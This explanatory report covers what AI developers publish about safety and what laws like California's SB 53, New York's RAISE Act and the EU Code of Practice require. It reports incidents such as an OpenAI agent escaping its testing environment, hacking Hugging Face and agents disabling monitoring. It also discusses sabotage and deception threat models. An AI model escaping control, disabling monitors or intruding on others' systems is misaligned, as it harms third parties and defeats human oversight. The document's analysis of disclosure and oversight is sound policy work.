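# What AI developers should publish about safety, and at what length

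## Which safety documents developers publish, and who reads them

Safety disclosure is the information AI developers publish about the risks of their systems and how they manage them. It includes test results that accompany a new model, standing policies on extreme risks, periodic estimates of how large those risks are, accounts of accidents and, at some companies, a passage in the annual report. These documents range from a page or two to several hundred pages. Developers began publishing them voluntarily, but since January 2026 California law has required developers of the most advanced models to publish some of them.

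### The terms the documents share

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers need something they can measure, so California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) counts a general-purpose model as a frontier model if its training, including later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The amount of computation is only a rough proxy for ability, and the law tells a state department to reconsider the definition every year.

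*Evaluations* test what a model can do and how it tends to behave. Some, called benchmarks, are scored sets of exam questions. Others, such as uplift trials, involve people. In an uplift trial, researchers measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task. Developers compare the results with a *capability threshold*, the level of ability at which they expect a model to pose severe risk unless they add protections. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The comparison includes OpenAI's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" if, among other things, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat.

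*Safeguards* are measures that keep a model's capabilities from causing harm: classifiers that block dangerous requests, limits on who gets access, monitoring, and security against theft of the model's weights (the numbers it learns in training, which a thief would need to run a copy). Developers also test these safeguards. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to break out of the isolated environments where it trains new ones.

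*Catastrophic risk* has the least settled meaning of these terms. Under California's SB 53, it means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a type listed in the law, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the term means the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company expressly declines to adopt a statutory definition there. An incident that killed sixty people could meet SB 53's definition but would fall far short of Anthropic's examples. Readers therefore need to know which definition a developer is using to interpret its claim that catastrophic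 risk is "very low".

### The kinds of document

The *model card* is the oldest of these documents. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), after commercial face-recognition systems already in use were found to make far more errors on darker-skinned women. They suggested that whoever releases a model attach a record of one to two pages under nine headings, from intended use to caveats. Its core is performance figures for separate groups of people and for combinations of groups, because a face detector can do well on women overall and on darker-skinned people overall and still fail darker-skinned women. The card also lists uses the developer advises against, an idea the researchers took from warning labels on food and toys. Prospective users read it to find out whether the model works for a given job and for the people it will affect.

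The *system card* began as a way to describe a whole AI product, because a model card covers only the model and most products combine it with other models, filters and rules. Meta introduced system cards in 2022 to show how these parts perform a task together, according to *AI System Disclosures* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency. Frontier developers now use the name for a larger document, published with a new model, that contains test results, safeguards and the reasons for release. Some still call it a model card. Its readers want to know what the new model can do and why the developer thought it safe enough to release.

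A *safety framework*, which predates any particular model, sets out how a developer will identify, measure and limit catastrophic risk, usually by naming capability thresholds and the safeguards each one requires. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. METR compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found measures against misuse in all of them, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight, so a framework does not necessarily include a promise to stop. Developers also change their promises. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it cannot commit to following those recommendations on its own.

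The *risk report* is a newer kind of document. It is organized around a danger, such as misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend), rather than around a model, as a system card is. It gives the developer's view of how much risk remains after safeguards and whether the benefits justify it. METR (2025) reviewed a pilot version, in which Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on catastrophic risk from its AI systems more generally, and its policy is now to publish one every three to six months, whether or not it has a new model to release.

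According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, the company used the second of these reports to raise its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, which made its earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons look worse. Changes like these are hard to see in a system card, which covers one new model.

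SB 53 created the *transparency report*, which a frontier developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report covers basic facts, such as what the model is for and how to contact the company, and the largest developers add summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. A system card can serve as the transparency report. Large online platforms also publish "transparency reports", but those cover their moderation of users' posts.

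Developers write *incident reports* after something has gone wrong, to establish what happened and whether it could happen again. Californian law requires them to send some of these reports to the state's emergency-services office. Those reports stay confidential, but the office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. Companies also publish some incident reports voluntarily. In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from a supposedly isolated testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI has since released detailed technical and independent reports on this. Anthropic's threat intelligence reports are similar but cover people's misuse of its models. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) mentions one case from the September 2026 edition, a domestic surveillance system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards in Mali.

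The last type of document is the *annual financial or sustainability report*, which covers the whole company. Investors use the financial report to learn what could affect the firm's earnings and value, while the sustainability report covers the firm's effects on people and the environment. For years these reports mattered little for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had no public shareholders. Zvi noted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post of October 2026, that Anthropic had filed its S-1, the document a company submits to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it first sells shares to the public. The sale followed in November.

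### From voluntary to partly compulsory

Mitchell and colleagues recommended model cards in 2019 but could not require them, and for several years each developer decided what to put in one. NTIA found that Meta's card for its first LLaMA model broke the training data down by source, to the nearest half per cent, while the card for LLaMA 2 mentioned only a new mix of publicly available data. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 sixteen companies promised to write one; four more joined later. California's legislature then concluded, in its findings for SB 53, that some developers were not reporting consistently or in enough detail to protect the public. The governor signed the law on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). New York and Illinois have adopted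 similar approaches, and the European Union has its own rules. Some publication is still voluntary, including Anthropic's risk reports. In October 2026 Zvi was discussing a draft federal bill, written by Anthropic, that would override significant parts of state law.

### The readers and their decisions

Investors consider safety where problems could make a company lose money, customers or permission to operate. Allison-Hope and Wallace, who both come from sustainability reporting, suggest that investors need to know where the real risks concentrate, how the company's strategy compares with its competitors', and who in management and on the board is responsible for risk. Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations for this kind of disclosure, and Allison-Hope consults for it. They therefore have a stake in the matter, although a shareholder in an oil company would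 ask much the same questions.

Legislators deciding whether to write new rules face what *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), calls an evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave the public exposed. On this account, SB 53's main purpose is to produce evidence for later laws.

A regulator has the narrower task of deciding whether a company has broken existing rules. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes his office's allegation that the company "misled and endangered the public". Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) recounts that OpenAI pointed to its published reports in its defence. Bonta cited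 OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had disabled monitoring. A cautious company lawyer might conclude from the case that publishing less is safer.

The customer who builds a model into a product has to decide whether it suits the purpose and what protections to add around it. The questions are often very specific. François, Mitchell and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*, take the case of an engineer who must choose software to detect images of child sexual abuse. How many AI-generated images does it miss? Does it do worse on video than on stills? Without answers, they write, teams set the detection threshold wrongly, send human reviewers to the wrong places, or give up on the tool. A team that knows where its classifier is weak can route those images to a person. In November 2026 OpenAI published a model card with evaluation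 details for a classifier of this type, which Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, welcomed as a rare move in the field. (Margaret Mitchell, first author of the original model-card paper, co-wrote both articles, so the enthusiasm for cards is no surprise.)

Safety researchers use these documents to decide whether to believe a developer's conclusion and what to study next. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's February 2026 claim that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research, and judged that the report did not adequately support it. This judgment is about the argument, so the risk could still be very low. Researchers can judge an argument this way only if they have the developer's reasoning and evidence as well as its risk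 rating.

Members of the public decide whether to use a product, what to let their children do with it, and perhaps how to vote. Mitchell and colleagues also had in mind people already harmed by a model, who might use its model card to seek a remedy. Long documents serve all these people badly, as a group of Berkeley researchers told NTIA. In practice, much of the public relies on journalists and campaign groups to read the documents for them.

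The same fact can be useful to one of these readers and useless to another. In November 2026, Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines the results of many benchmarks. A software company choosing between the two models can use this, and so can a researcher tracking the pace of progress. A legislator cannot use it to judge whether either model could help someone build a weapon, and an investor cannot use it to predict next year's legal costs. It may not help every customer either, since the engineer with the abuse-detection problem needs an error rate on one kind of image. The name of the director responsible for safety may matter to the investor but will not help that engineer.

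A developer writing a safety document for these readers therefore has to decide what to include, because they need different facts for different decisions. It also has to decide how long the document should be, since a researcher wants the full methods and a parent may spend ten minutes reading it. Finally, it has to decide what it may leave out, since some details would help an attacker or a competitor and others would merely embarrass the company.

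## What the law requires developers to publish

The law requires developers to publish much less about safety than a typical system card contains. California's SB 53 has the most direct effect, because most of the leading American developers are based in the state. The European Union asks for more detail, but most of it goes to a regulator.

### What SB 53 makes public

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a *frontier developer* as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model above the law's computation threshold. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

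With each new or substantially modified model, every frontier developer must publish a transparency report that gives:

- the developer's website
- a way for a person to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

Only the last two are even loosely related to safety. A company with revenue of $400 million could release the most capable model in the world and meet this requirement in half a page, without publishing any test results.

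A large frontier developer must add summaries of:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, carried out under its own safety framework
- the results of those assessments
- the extent to which third-party evaluators took part
- the other steps it took to follow its framework for this model

These are the facts a legislator or researcher would want, but the law does not define "summaries". A developer that used no outside evaluators can satisfy the third item by saying so, and one that did use them does not have to name them or publish their reports. The first item depends on the developer's framework, so a framework that calls for few assessments leaves little to summarise.

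The developer also has some say over when a report is due. Its framework must explain how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, and the law sets no test for this. A model also doesn't need a transparency report while the developer uses it only internally or gives it to outsiders mainly for development or evaluation. This matters because some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened before release. OpenAI had not released one of the two models behind the Hugging Face attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

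Large developers must also publish the safety framework itself. They have to describe how they approach ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of third parties, security for unreleased model weights, incident response and internal governance. Another is the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the people and systems overseeing it. Developers must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a material change, publish the new version with a justification.

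The act requires large developers to describe their approach but does not prescribe one. For example, a large developer must explain how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the act sets no minimum role for them. Once the developer publishes its framework, it must comply with it, and the state can penalise it if it does not. Readers therefore have some reason to trust a specific promise, but developers also have a reason to make fewer of them, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

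### What goes to the state in confidence

Under SB 53, the public learns little about models that developers use internally, but the state should learn more. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and report to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff who need the information, and the summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

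All frontier developers, whatever their revenue, must report a *critical safety incident* to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office's reporting form must cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents.

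The law defines an incident narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control over a model counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about also counts, as does a model deceiving its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into another company's servers and injures nobody may fit none of these categories. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) calls this a high bar and reports that advocates of tighter regulation want to lower it so that the law covers more incidents like the recent hackings.

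SB 53 gives the state another way to hear about problems. Developers may not stop employees who work on these risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the attorney general or federal authorities, and may not retaliate against those who do. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. This part of the law defines an incident slightly more broadly, and includes stolen weights that lead to property damage.

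### False statements and penalties

SB 53's broadest rule prohibits frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The rule is not limited to the documents that SB 53 requires, so on its face it covers blog posts and interviews as well as system cards.

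An exception covers statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a developer calls a model's biological risk "very low" after running the best tests available, the exception should protect it even if a better test later shows otherwise. The exception should not protect a developer that sincerely believed the same claim but had barely tested the model.

SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to correct a statement that was reasonable at the time. Anthropic disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers in a risk report that no law required it to publish. A reader relying on an old system card has no assurance under the act that the developer will say when the card's conclusions stop being true, unless the matter comes up in a later release or a change to the framework.

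The penalty for a violation depends on its severity and is at most $1 million, which is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer. Only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty clause applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers face no fine under this clause if they breach their duties to publish, report incidents and avoid misleading statements.

Older laws may therefore be a bigger threat to a developer. California's suit against OpenAI alleges public nuisance and violation of the state's Unfair Competition Law, CBS News reports. The attorney general wants a court to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from the practices he calls risky, according to the Associated Press. He also alleges that OpenAI's "lack of transparency" hides the extent of its violations. If that argument succeeds, a developer could publish everything SB 53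 requires and still face a large claim over what it told the public.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it, and the amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report on new models when they release them. The clearest difference is that New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days. New York's fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law also creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. As in California, developers do not need an independent audit before they publish. The act applies from January 2027, so its results can't be judged yet.

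Illinois' SB 315 is a similar law. In their Carnegie report on California's SB 53, Ziosi and colleagues credit the law with inspiring the frameworks in both states, so other states can copy a weakness in its wording.

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet those duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must still show that they comply with the Act.

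Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, a signatory writes a framework and then a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. It sends both to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Model Report describes the model and its behaviour, explains why the signatory considers the risks acceptable, and documents how the signatory identified, analysed and reduced them. It must also state the foreseeable conditions under which this justification would no longer hold, and include any reports from independent external evaluators.

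The AI Office normally receives all this by the time the model goes on the European market. Signatories have to publish only summarised versions of the framework and the Model Report, and only if and to the extent that publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information, but the summaries must include a high-level description of the assessment results and the safeguards. Signatories do not have to publish a summary for a model that the Code treats as at least as safe as one already assessed.

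This condition makes publication depend on whether outsiders need the information to deal with the risk, and the signatory makes the first judgment. A company could argue that nobody else needs a summary because the AI Office has the full report. A researcher could answer that outsiders can't know whether they would have found a mistake in a report they haven't seen. SB 53 avoids this dispute by requiring summaries at each release, although it requires far less underlying documentation.

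### No required length, and little required depth

The table compares these duties for a large developer.

| Regime | Public content | Confidential content | Timing | Required detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; seven basic facts and four summaries for each model | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports | Transparency report by release; changed framework within 30 days; internal-use summaries every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule; incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | A list of topics |
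| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; reports on new models | Incident reports | Model report by release; incidents within 72 hours | A list of topics, close to California's |
| European Union, Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks | Full framework and Model Report; serious-incident reports | Model Report normally by market release; incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | A long list for the AI Office; high-level descriptions for the public |

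None of the three sets a length or template for the public safety document. The Code comes closest to setting a minimum depth. For each relevant evaluation, a signatory must give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. This requirement doesn't apply to the public summary. The EU does have a compulsory template for a public document about the content used to train a model, but that document doesn't cover the model's safety.

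The findings in California's SB 53 call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", but the law makes reporting mandatory without standardising it. A large developer might write that it had assessed a model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, that the model had reached none of its thresholds, that one outside organisation had run tests, and that it had applied the safeguards in its framework. Those few lines address all four summaries. It is uncertain whether a court would accept them, but nothing in the text plainly rules them out. A 300-page system card also satisfies the clause, since the law only encourages companies to match or exceed best practice.

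A reader can learn very little about how good a report is from the fact that it complies with the law. If one developer gives a result for a dangerous capability and another does not, the reader cannot tell whether the second developer skipped the test, ran it and disliked the result, or thought the result too minor to mention. A long report may be no easier to use than a short one, because the law does not require developers to put the same measure under the same heading. A legislator trying to compare five companies has to search for matching results in five differently organised documents.

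One argument for leaving the form open is that tests go out of date quickly. A template written in 2025 might have obliged developers to keep reporting scores on exams that every leading model now passes. That is a good reason to revise a template often, and perhaps to keep particular benchmarks out of it, but a weaker reason to have no common headings. Whichever tests are in use, readers will want to know who tested a model and what would change the developer's conclusion.

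### The first year of SB 53

Ziosi and colleagues published their study in November 2026, a little over a year after the governor signed the law. They describe the law's approach as "trust but verify", in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies check their claims. They write that hypothetical risks became documented ones over that year, as models exploited unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

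The companies' part of this arrangement is more developed than the government's. SB 53 gives no state body a specific right to inspect a model or to demand the full assessment behind a published summary. The state has to rely on what developers send it, employees who come forward, and the attorney general's ability to sue. The study therefore recommends that California build up its capacity for evaluation and make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. It also recommends that the state prepare for *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI takes over the work of developing better AI.

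It lists choices California still has to make, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. After a year, the state still hasn't settled how much detail a framework needs, and until it does, each company will decide for itself.

The study's contributors have inside knowledge of the subject, which has advantages and drawbacks. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the confidential reports, and others have moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies that write them.

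### California's proposals of November 2026

In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend ways to strengthen the law, including ways to extend the reporting duty to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", CalMatters reported. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, with the emergency-services office and outside experts, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report is dated 16 November, and Newsom presented it in Washington two days later.

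*California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) describes proposals under which the state, rather than companies, would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. For readers of safety documents, these proposals on standards and auditors matter more than the power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, which received most of the headlines. If the legislature agrees, the standards would be the obvious place to set common headings and a minimum depth for those documents.

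Licensed auditors, known as independent verification organisations, would turn the standards into test procedures. UA.News reports that the auditors would have sufficient access to the models and would give regulators unredacted findings. A regulator could then compare a developer's public summary with the auditors' findings on the same model, which SB 53 does not currently provide for.

CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists further changes. Developers would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development. This figure would be unusually useful because readers could track a single number from year to year and compare it between companies,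 provided the state defines how to count it.

The panel also worried about who chooses the auditor. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories so that the work continues. The panel suggested that the state consider assigning auditors. Licensing alone would not remove this pressure, because a licensed auditor that depends on one client still has a reason to please it.

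These recommendations are not yet binding. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December 2026, and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. His statement, as quoted by CalMatters, does not mention a standard form for public reports. The recommendations also cover only catastrophic risk, so they would be of little direct use to the engineer choosing an image classifier.

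### The case against wider duties

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and the ability to shut models down. Several of the largest developers had fiercely opposed it. SB 53 was the compromise, and a California Assembly committee analysis called its approach "very light-touch". Opponents of further duties can argue that if the state now adds audits, companies that accepted a publication law will be under something closer to the bill they fought.

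Cost is a serious objection to the audits. Testing throughout a model's development takes staff time, computing power and access to material that companies guard closely. The panel would also add a surcharge to auditors' fees to pay for a public computing cluster. Clearer publication would cost little by comparison. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and a large developer must already summarise the assessments it has carried out, so the added work would be putting those summaries under common headings.

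Legislators wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and a fixed compliance cost is a heavier burden for a firm with less revenue. But SB 53 applies only to companies that train models with an enormous amount of computation, so its "smaller" frontier developers are not small in the ordinary sense. A model's danger also depends on its capabilities, not its maker's sales, and the legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future. A sensible middle course would exempt these firms from costly audits but ask each for a short statement of which dangerous capabilities it tested for and what it found.

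The remaining objection is that states should not be making these rules. *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say* (Jackson, 2025) reports that sponsors of a federal bill to bar state AI regulation for ten years preferred one national framework to a patchwork of state laws. The Senate removed the ban in July 2025, but the Trump administration has continued to oppose state regulation through executive orders. Its June 2026 order on advanced models offers developers a voluntary framework and sets up classified tests of cyber capabilities, according to National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk*. Classified results will not help customers or outside researchers, though they may help the government.

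The complaint about patchwork rules has some substance, since a developer could face three different incident deadlines in California, New York and the EU. California's 2025 policy report argued that carefully targeted state rules could align with those elsewhere and still protect residents. To limit conflicts, SB 53 overrides local rules on the same subject within California, lets the emergency-services office accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard at least equivalent to the state's, and gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's new proposals or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". A federal law with a common form for public reports would answer the complaint and help readers compare developers,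 but one that only cancelled the state duties would leave readers with whatever each company chose to publish.

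## What a reader needs in order to check a claim about risk

When a developer writes "we judge the risk to be low", nobody outside the company can tell from that sentence alone whether it is right. To check it, a reader needs the facts behind it, such as test results, safeguards and past incidents, and the reasoning that leads from those facts to "low". The reader also needs to know what the developer decided to do as a result.

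Suppose a developer tests whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon. If it publishes its reasoning without the facts, readers can check whether the argument is consistent but must take its premises on trust. If it publishes the facts without the reasoning, an expert can form her own view but can't find where she and the developer disagree. She may think the test was too easy, while the developer was relying on its filters and gave the test little weight. If the developer leaves out the decision, readers learn how large it thinks the risk is but not how much risk it was willing to accept.

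### The contents of Anthropic's risk reports

Version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, commits Anthropic to publishing facts, reasoning and decisions in each risk report. The facts begin with *threat models*, the specific ways a model might contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic must cover at least four: known kinds of chemical and biological weapon, novel kinds, sabotage by misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research that speeds up dangerous technologies. It must also give its criteria for choosing threats, so a reader can ask why it left one out. For each AI model in the report, the company sets out its evidence about capabilities and behaviour, lists the safeguards and discusses how well they work. The facts must be complete up to a stated date no more than 30 days before publication.

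The reasoning must lead to a conclusion about *absolute risk*, the danger that remains after safeguards, for each threat and overall. Companies often prefer to discuss *marginal risk*, the amount their own models add to the danger that other companies' models already pose. Marginal risk can be far smaller than absolute risk. If ten companies sell models that can all help make the same weapon, each can truthfully say that withdrawing its own would change little, although together they have made the world more dangerous. Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risk even where its marginal risk is small. If it finds that industry-wide risk is high but goes ahead partly on the grounds that its marginal risk is small, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with its competitors' and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If that argument plays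 a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its decision justify the risks, and why. Each report must also cover notable changes and lapses in safeguards since the last one, missed safety goals, and any decision to start using a high-risk model internally between reports. This review may be the most valuable part for outsiders because it lets them check earlier claims against later events, as Anthropic's disclosure of the eleven-month gap in its classifiers did.

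In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February under an earlier version of the policy, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage and from known weapons "very low but not negligible", from automated research "very low", and from novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". It spent about 45 pages on sabotage, arguing from four numbered claims (one is that the model could not undermine the tests of its own alignment) and then examining eight ways sabotage might happen. It spent five pages on automated research, which had the lowest rating, and METR found that section inadequately supported. A short argument can be enough when a model plainly lacks an ability, and Anthropic did think Claude Opus 4.6 was far from automating all the work involved, but readers need to be able to see why.

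The judgment about benefits is harder to check than any of these ratings. Anthropic argued in its summary that carrying on passes "a societal cost-benefit test" because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. To check that argument, a reader would have to guess how the industry would behave without Anthropic at the frontier.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI committed in 2025 to publishing the scope of its testing, its capability evaluations in each risk category it tracks, its reasons for deploying the model, and any other decisive context. The main difference from Anthropic's current policy is that OpenAI's commitment concerns the decision to deploy a particular model, and does not require an estimate of the absolute risk remaining across the company or a review of what has changed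 since the last estimate. In 2025 Anthropic made a vaguer promise, to release "key information" about evaluation and deployment.

Google DeepMind's commitments are harder to compare with these. Version 3.0 of its framework gives examples of safeguards for internal uses in which a model might undermine human control, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Readers can't tell from an example whether the company has put the safeguard in place, and even a promise to use it would not commit the company to publishing how well it works.

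Vagueness of this kind is common. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. The scores measure written commitments, and a company may do more than it promises, but readers can't check its decisions against a limit it hasn't stated.

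### The STREAM standard

A full set of promises still leaves open whether a reader can interpret a particular test result. STREAM is a reporting standard for one kind of fact, benchmark results on chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues drafted it and revised it with comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

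- which threat the test bears on, and what a high or low score would show
- how the testers built and graded the test
- how they drew out the model's abilities
- how the model performed, and with what uncertainty
- how people, or some other point of comparison, performed
- what the developer concluded, and what would have changed its mind

A developer earns one point, half a point or nothing on each criterion. For a comparison with human experts, for instance, it earns half a point for giving their number and qualifications, and the full point for also describing how it recruited them. The details must be in the model's own report, not only in the paper that introduced the benchmark. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about it.

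STREAM measures only the reporting, so a high score is not a sign that the model is safe. A developer that describes a bad test thoroughly will score well, and readers will then be able to see that the test was bad.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the spring 2025 system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria it counted, 16 were partly met by at least one card, and the other seven were met by none. None of the cards gave an example question, a full account of how testers drew out the model's abilities, or a concrete result that would have overturned its conclusions.

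Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no intervals. Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests, and the differences on the other three were plausibly within the margin of error. The experts had taken a harder version of the virology test, so that comparison favors the model. The cards were published before STREAM, and all three reviewers had helped write STREAM, so the findings are more a baseline for later cards than a judgment of the companies. The reviewers did invite each company's safety team to dispute the findings.

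### Making "70% on a virology test" usable

Suppose a system card states only that a model "scored 70% on a virology test". The figures below are invented unless a source is named.

A reader first needs to know what the test required. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, when they had to pick one answer to each question. When SecureBio, which made the test, later required the models to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, as Reed and colleagues recount. Someone relying on the system card would have concluded that the new model was no better at virology than the old one. The reader also needs to know whether the developer tested the underlying model, a finished product with its safeguards, or people using the product. NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation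 Practice* (2026) makes this distinction because each kind of test can support different conclusions. If the product's filters blocked some of the questions, for example, the score understates what the model knows.

A score is more precise when the test has more questions. With 40 questions, a score of 70% has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 56% to 84%. With 400 questions, it narrows to about 66% to 74%. This calculation assumes the questions are independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if many of them concern the same few techniques.

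The reader also needs a human baseline. Suppose 20 virologists with internet access but no AI averaged 55%, with an interval of 48% to 62%. The model's score of 70% is clearly higher than theirs on the 400-question test, but on the 40-question test its lead could be luck. If the virologists had averaged 90%, the model's score would look much less worrying.

Readers also need to know how hard the testers tried, because a determined attacker will do more than ask each question once. In an illustrative table in the STREAM paper, a fictional model's score rises from 47% to 64% when testers give it better supporting software and more computing time, and count the best of five attempts. If the testers made little effort, readers should treat a score of 70% as a minimum.

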